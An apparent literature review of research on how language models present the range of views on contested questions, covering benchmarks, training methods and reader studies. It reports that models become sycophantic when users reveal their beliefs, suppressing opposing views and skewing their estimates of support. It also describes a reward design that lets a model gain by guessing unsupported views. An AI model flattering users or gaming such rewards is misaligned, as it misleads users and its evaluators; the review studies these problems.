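Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, collect views that people volunteered, whereas survey participants are paid to answer researchers' questions in a few sentences. Their dataset, WildSCOPE, contains about 1,200 threads from three communities on the discussion site Reddit: AskEconomics, AskPolitics and "Am I the Asshole". In the last of these, people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong.

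The PluralEval evaluation method splits each comment into single opinions, clusters them, and summarises each cluster to form a reference set of views for the thread. A language model then checks which of these views a reply expresses. Because the method compares lists of views, it can measure validity as well as coverage. However, the validity score counts even reasonable views as errors if no commenter mentioned them.

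The main finding is that models are sycophantic when a prompt reveals what the user believes, covering less of the range and suppressing opposing views. A user who mentions an opinion before asking a question is therefore less likely to see the case against it, even though an overview would be most useful in that situation.

A user's stated belief also distorts a model's judgement of what other people think. Mundada and colleagues gave models two opinions from a thread and asked which had more support, using Reddit votes as the correct answer. One version of the test used pairs of opinions from "Am I the Asshole" threads that differed by at least ten votes. GPT-4.1 chose correctly 77.4% of the time under neutral conditions and 71.2% of the time when the prompt revealed the user's belief. The six-point drop is modest, but it matters for the proposal that models label each view with its level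 of support, because the labels would shift towards what the user already thinks.

In the paper's published reviews, reviewers raised several doubts about the coverage scores, and one asked whether the program that matches replies to opinions is reliable. Mundada and colleagues checked 100 of its decisions by hand, and it agreed with human raters 80% of the time. Most of its errors were counting two opinions as a match when they were on the same topic but subtly different. Mundada and colleagues argue that this affects all models alike, so comparisons between models still hold. That is plausible, but the absolute coverage figures are probably too high.

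Another reviewer pointed out that the main experiment counts the views a model expresses over several replies, although a user normally reads only one. A model that argued for a different side each time could score well without covering the range of views in any one reply.

A reviewer also wanted evidence that people find higher-scoring replies more pluralistic. Mundada and colleagues answered that raters would first have to know every view in the discussion, which is hard to arrange. OvertonBench avoids this problem by asking each person only about their own view. But it needs new participants for every question, while PluralEval can use any archive of discussions. Reddit's users are disproportionately male, and Mundada and colleagues accept that their results describe the platform rather than the public.

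### Four papers

The survey by Wu and Bodhwani has four entries on Overton pluralism, of which only OvertonBench and PluralEval had passed peer review. The third is the training method by Fu and colleagues. The fourth is a borderline case. Its paper describes the subject as distributional pluralism, but the survey's single coder reclassified it because it measures coverage rather than frequencies.

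*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) studies creative writing rather than opinions. The researchers asked five small open models for unusual uses of everyday objects, words with unrelated meanings, and Harry Potter fan fiction. They counted a human response as covered if at least one model output was close to it in meaning. They also measured how many model outputs fell within the range of human responses, which is a form of validity.

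On the object task, the models covered 35% of the human responses on average, and 94% of their outputs were within the human range. Raising the temperature setting, which makes a model's output more random, increased coverage from 21% to 50% but lowered the share of outputs within the human range from 97% to 92%, a drop that a benchmark measuring only coverage would not show.

Yang and colleagues also measured a human baseline, which OvertonBench lacks. They tested how well one group of people covers the responses of another group of the same size, and coverage was about 89% on each task. The realistic target for models is therefore 89% rather than 100%, and they are still far below it. Nobody has run the equivalent test for opinions, which would involve asking skilled writers to produce balanced overviews and having OvertonBench participants rate them. If those overviews scored 0.6, a model's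 0.4 would look much better than it does against a maximum of 1.

To fill the gap in tests by country or social group, Wu and Bodhwani propose a benchmark that would put the same question to several well-sampled groups and ask each group which views it holds and which it considers relevant or defensible. The judgments of relevance and defensibility would provide the test of reasonableness that OvertonBench omits, and would show where groups disagree about the boundary of the window.

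## Experiments on making models present more views

Before researchers built methods to make models present more views, they studied the effects of ordinary post-training. They found that it made a model's answers to the same question more alike, but also made each answer more likely to present both sides.

### What ordinary post-training does

Sorensen and colleagues gave base models and their post-trained versions multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys. For each question they compared the probabilities a model assigned to the answers, P, with the shares of people in a country who chose them, Q. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares both distributions with their average, M:

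d(P, Q) = √(½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The distance is 0 when the model's distribution of answers matches the population's exactly. With base-2 logarithms, it is 1 when the model and the population have no answers in common, and 0.56 when people split evenly between two answers but the model always gives one of them.

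Post-training raised the distance between the answers of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model from 2023, and those of US respondents from 0.37 to 0.53. For comparison, the distance between American and Japanese respondents is 0.26. Post-training moved every model tested further from respondents in the United States, Japan and Germany. GPT-3 was an exception on a separate personality test, where its distance from people's answers fell from 0.60 to 0.44. Sorensen and colleagues advise caution about that result because they could not confirm that the two versions OpenAI offered were a base model and its post-trained counterpart.

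These distances measure only distributional pluralism. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, looked at free-form answers instead. They put 434 controversial yes/no questions and 50 open-ended ones to the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, and collected five answers to each question from each model. On the controversial questions, the average vocabulary overlap between two answers to the same question rose from 0.17 in the base model to 0.36 in the chat model, and the average length rose from 37 words to 412. GPT-4 sorted the answers by stance. Most of the base model's answers said yes or no, while most of the chat model's presented both sides.

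Both findings can be true because one is about how much the answers differ from each other and the other is about what each answer contains. Suppose the base model answers a question "yes" three times and "no" twice, while the chat model sets out both cases all five times. The chat model's answers are more alike, but a user who asks once sees more of the range of views. Lake and colleagues also checked whether the chat model had dropped useful material, and found that most of the missing material came from unhelpful base-model answers. With well-chosen examples and hints in the prompt, the base model could produce answers very similar to the chat model's, which suggests that post-training brought out an existing ability.

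Checking whether a reply gives both sides is a much weaker test than asking people whether they feel represented. A reply needs only two positions to pass, but participants in OvertonBench formed six clusters on gun control. GPT-4 also judges whether a side is present, and the people who hold that view might find it buried or badly put. This may be why models did so much better when Fisher and colleagues counted replies with several viewpoints than when OvertonBench's participants rated model replies.

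### Asking several models

One way to increase coverage is to give a model material from people with different outlooks. In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) trained six small "community" models on news and social media from the American left, centre and right. When a user asks a question, each community model writes a comment, and a larger main model combines the comments into one reply. The main model needs no retraining, so the method works with closed systems such as ChatGPT. If a group is missing, a developer can add another community model.

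Feng and colleagues tested Modular Pluralism on ValuePrism, a dataset that pairs everyday situations with the values, rights and duties that bear on them. They used an entailment model to check how many of the listed values each reply reflected. For the two main models the paper concentrates on, coverage was higher than with the best alternative method, by 27.8% for Llama 2 13B and 50.3% for ChatGPT. The alternatives included telling the main model to reflect diverse values. These are relative gains from a low base. With the six community models, the replies covered only about 15% of the values for Llama 2 13B and 29% for ChatGPT. Adding community models trained on the cultures of different continents raised coverage to 25% and 38%.

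Five human annotators and GPT-4 also judged Modular Pluralism's replies more pluralistic than the alternatives. But the main model's final replies reflected only 51% of the community models' comments. About a third of the sentences in the replies contained material that no community model had supplied. Feng and colleagues see this as the main model filling gaps, which may be right, but they didn't test whether the additions were reasonable.

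Modular Pluralism did worse on health questions. *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) tests coverage with 1,649 health-related situations, each paired with about seven values. The values for "abstain from vaccination", for example, include health, autonomy and the duty to protect others. Prompting for diverse views beat Modular Pluralism with all eight post-trained models. On average, replies covered 30% of the values with this prompting, 26% with no special instruction and 20% with Modular Pluralism.

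Shetty and colleagues credit the success of prompting to steady improvement in language models. That can't be the whole explanation, because one of the eight models was Llama 2 13B, which Feng and colleagues had also used. With this model, Modular Pluralism again covered about 15% of the values, but prompting, which had done worse than Modular Pluralism in the earlier paper, now covered 33%. The questions and the wording of the prompts probably matter as much as the method.

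The test also favours long replies. The entailment model checks a reply sentence by sentence, so each extra sentence is another chance to match a value. ChatGPT's replies averaged 11.6 sentences when prompted for diverse views and 5.2 under Modular Pluralism, which often puts several arguments in one sentence. Part of the gap may therefore be due to reply length, although prompting also did best against Modular Pluralism when human annotators compared the replies. Later methods such as *VISPA* (2026) still use an entailment model to score coverage.

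A longer summary would not have covered all the values in VITAL, since the six community models' comments together covered only 48% of them. Shetty and colleagues tried replacing the community models with one small model playing different health-related roles. Six roles covered 44% of the values and ten covered 49%, so it may not be worth training special community models.

### Training a model to cover more views

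Fu and colleagues trained a model to give the overview by itself. Their method, OP-GRPO, started from about 31,000 ValuePrism situations. Many of the listed perspectives were nearly identical, so the researchers removed the duplicates and then added perspectives to the shorter lists to bring them up to five. They then had a larger model write 16,000 example replies, each with a list of perspectives followed by a readable summary, and trained smaller models to imitate them.

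The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to the same prompt, a program scores each one, and training makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely. To score a reply, the program estimates how similar in meaning each perspective on the reply's list is to each reference view for the situation. It matches a perspective with a reference view only if each is the other's closest remaining option and their similarity is at least 0.70. It then removes both from further matching, so that a vague sentence about doing the right thing can't count as covering several reference views.

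Three rewards are added together:

- **Coverage**, up to 1.5, rises in steps with the share of reference views matched. A share of at least 0.6 earns 1.2, and a share of 0.8 or more earns the full 1.5.
- **Uniqueness**, up to 0.3, depends on the share of listed perspectives that are distinct from one another.
- **Format**, up to 0.2, is for following the template, with a deduction of 0.2 for near-duplicate lines.

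Take a situation with five reference views and three possible replies:

| Perspectives in the reply | Coverage | Uniqueness | Format | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three reference views, one of them stated twice | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Four different reference views | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| The same four, plus four distinct views that match nothing | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The reward discourages repetition. When Fu and colleagues removed the uniqueness term, the model's replies kept getting longer during training, whereas with the term their length levelled off. But the last two replies earn the same reward, even though half the perspectives in the third match nothing on the reference list. The reward doesn't penalize an unsupported view as long as it differs from the others, and the view might happen to match a reference, so the model has an incentive to guess. Including the fifth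 reference view doesn't increase the reward either, because four out of five already earns the maximum.

One of the paper's sample replies shows the effect. The reference list has five views on playing video games when there is no work to do, but the trained model gives ten, including a right to privacy. At most five can match, so the reply's validity against the list is at most one half. Some of the extra views may be reasonable, since the list is incomplete, but the training gives the model no way to learn which. Fu and colleagues don't report validity, which Wu and Bodhwani treat as essential evidence for a claim of Overton pluralism.

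### Does the trained model cover more?

Fu and colleagues tested the models on ValuePrism situations held back from training. They used an entailment model to estimate how likely each reply was to imply each reference view. The table gives the average of these estimates as a percentage, along with coverage scores on OvertonBench's 60 questions. The OP-GRPO models were not told to give several perspectives.

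| System | ValuePrism entailment test | OvertonBench questions, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted for several perspectives | 27.2 | 0.326 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained with OP-GRPO | 46.7 | 0.359 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted for several perspectives | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with OP-GRPO | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Modular Pluralism, with Qwen3-14B | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prompted for several perspectives | 34.0 | 0.421 |
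| GPT-5.4, prompted for several perspectives | 39.2 | 0.441 |

On the entailment test, a model with 3 billion parameters beats OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which has 20 billion, by 37%, and Modular Pluralism by 19%. Length probably doesn't explain the lead, because the small model's summaries averaged 327 tokens (word pieces), while GPT-OSS's replies averaged 897. The choice of entailment model matters more. With one alternative, the small model scored 25.8 and Modular Pluralism 26.0 on situations with ten reference views.

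The comparison with prompting favors the trained model. The prompted model was asked for viewpoints "such as historical, technical, ethical, social, economic, and future-oriented", but the reference views are values, rights and duties. It could therefore describe the history and economics of a practice well and still score badly. The trained model had seen thousands of examples of the same kind of view as the reference views, so some of the rise from 27.2 to 46.7 reflects learning which kind of view earns points.

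It is also unclear how much the reinforcement learning contributed, because Fu and colleagues don't report scores for models that had only imitated the example replies. The quality of the reward did matter. On situations with five reference views, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 54.6 with the full matching system and 30.1 with a cruder one. But the cruder reward could have made the model worse than it was after the imitation stage, so the difference doesn't show how much the full system improved it.

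Fu and colleagues describe the machine-generated reference views as "genuine human perspectives". Reviewers could reject poor suggestions, but that would not reveal views the language model had omitted. Values and duties also differ from opinions. Two people on opposite sides of the gun control debate may both appeal to safety, so a reply that mentions safety once may represent neither of them.

The OvertonBench questions are a better test because the views come from people, and the gains on them were much smaller. Training raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score from 0.326 to 0.359, below GPT-OSS and Modular Pluralism, both of which it had beaten on ValuePrism. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 0.337 to 0.428, roughly matching GPT-OSS. That is a useful result for a small model, but GPT-5.4 with a simple prompt scored higher.

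Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted the ratings for these replies, with no human participants. Fu and colleagues changed its instructions so that it judged whether a reply contained at least one clear perspective matching a person's view, instead of estimating whether the person would feel that the whole reply represented them. They argue that the original wording favours replies that take a single stance. The concern is fair, and the new wording is arguably closer to the definition of Overton pluralism. But it measures whether a view is present rather than whether its holders feel represented, so the scores aren't comparable with the human ones. Fu and colleagues call it an adjusted setting rather than a replacement for the benchmark.

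### How readers respond

All these experiments assume that people are better served by a reply with several views. The largest randomised test considered here is by Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They recruited 7,434 people in the United States and covered 20 divisive issues, including abortion and gun control. Each participant stated their position on four issues and rated one randomly chosen AI reply on each. Some replies were a model's default answer, some argued for one side, and others were balanced, with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence acknowledging that reasonable people disagree.

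The table shows average approval of the replies written by GPT-5.4, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Reply | People on the conservative side | People on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 |

People only slightly preferred replies that agreed with them to balanced ones. Approval was about 0.06 points lower for balanced replies than for agreeing ones, and about 0.21 points lower for opposing replies than for balanced ones. Balanced replies scored within 2% of agreeing ones on fairness.

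These figures bear on Sorensen and colleagues' worry that training on human ratings favours one-sided answers. If raters split evenly on an issue, a one-sided reply gets an average approval of about 0.61 and a balanced one about 0.69, so training to maximise average approval would favour the balanced reply. A one-sided reply would score higher only if more than about 78% of raters agreed with it. These are averages over all 20 issues, and results varied by issue. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced reply than for the one that agreed with them. Some participants objected to any mention of the other side, and one wrote that there were no "two sides of this coin" on school vouchers.

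The balanced replies presented only two sides, so the experiment can't show how people would react to the six views on gun control in OvertonBench. Stray and colleagues point out that adding one group's view can lower another group's approval, and that longer replies are harder to read. Readers already criticised the two-sided replies as unclear more often than the default ones.

A smaller experiment, *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), found a similar result for trust. Its 83 participants gave a balanced chatbot an average trust rating of 5.49, compared with 5.17 for one that reinforced their opinion and 4.56 for one that opposed it. The difference between the balanced and opposing chatbots was statistically significant.

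Trust and approval don't show that readers understand an issue better. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) measured perceived understanding in an experiment using a balanced text about data privacy. Some participants read the original, and others read a version that AI models had rewritten about 100 times in succession. Readers of the rewritten version felt they understood the issue less well, found the treatment less fair, and were less interested in discussing it with someone who disagreed. A reply from Modular Pluralism goes through only one such rewriting, so any loss would probably be much smaller. Still, the result suggests that rewriting can make a text much less useful even when it keeps both sides.

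None of these experiments compares how one-sided and multi-view answers change people's opinions. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), one-sided summaries that stressed either the benefits or the harms of an issue influenced readers' opinions, especially among those who trusted AI. Repeating that experiment with a third summary that covers the full range of views would show whether Overton pluralism reduces this influence.
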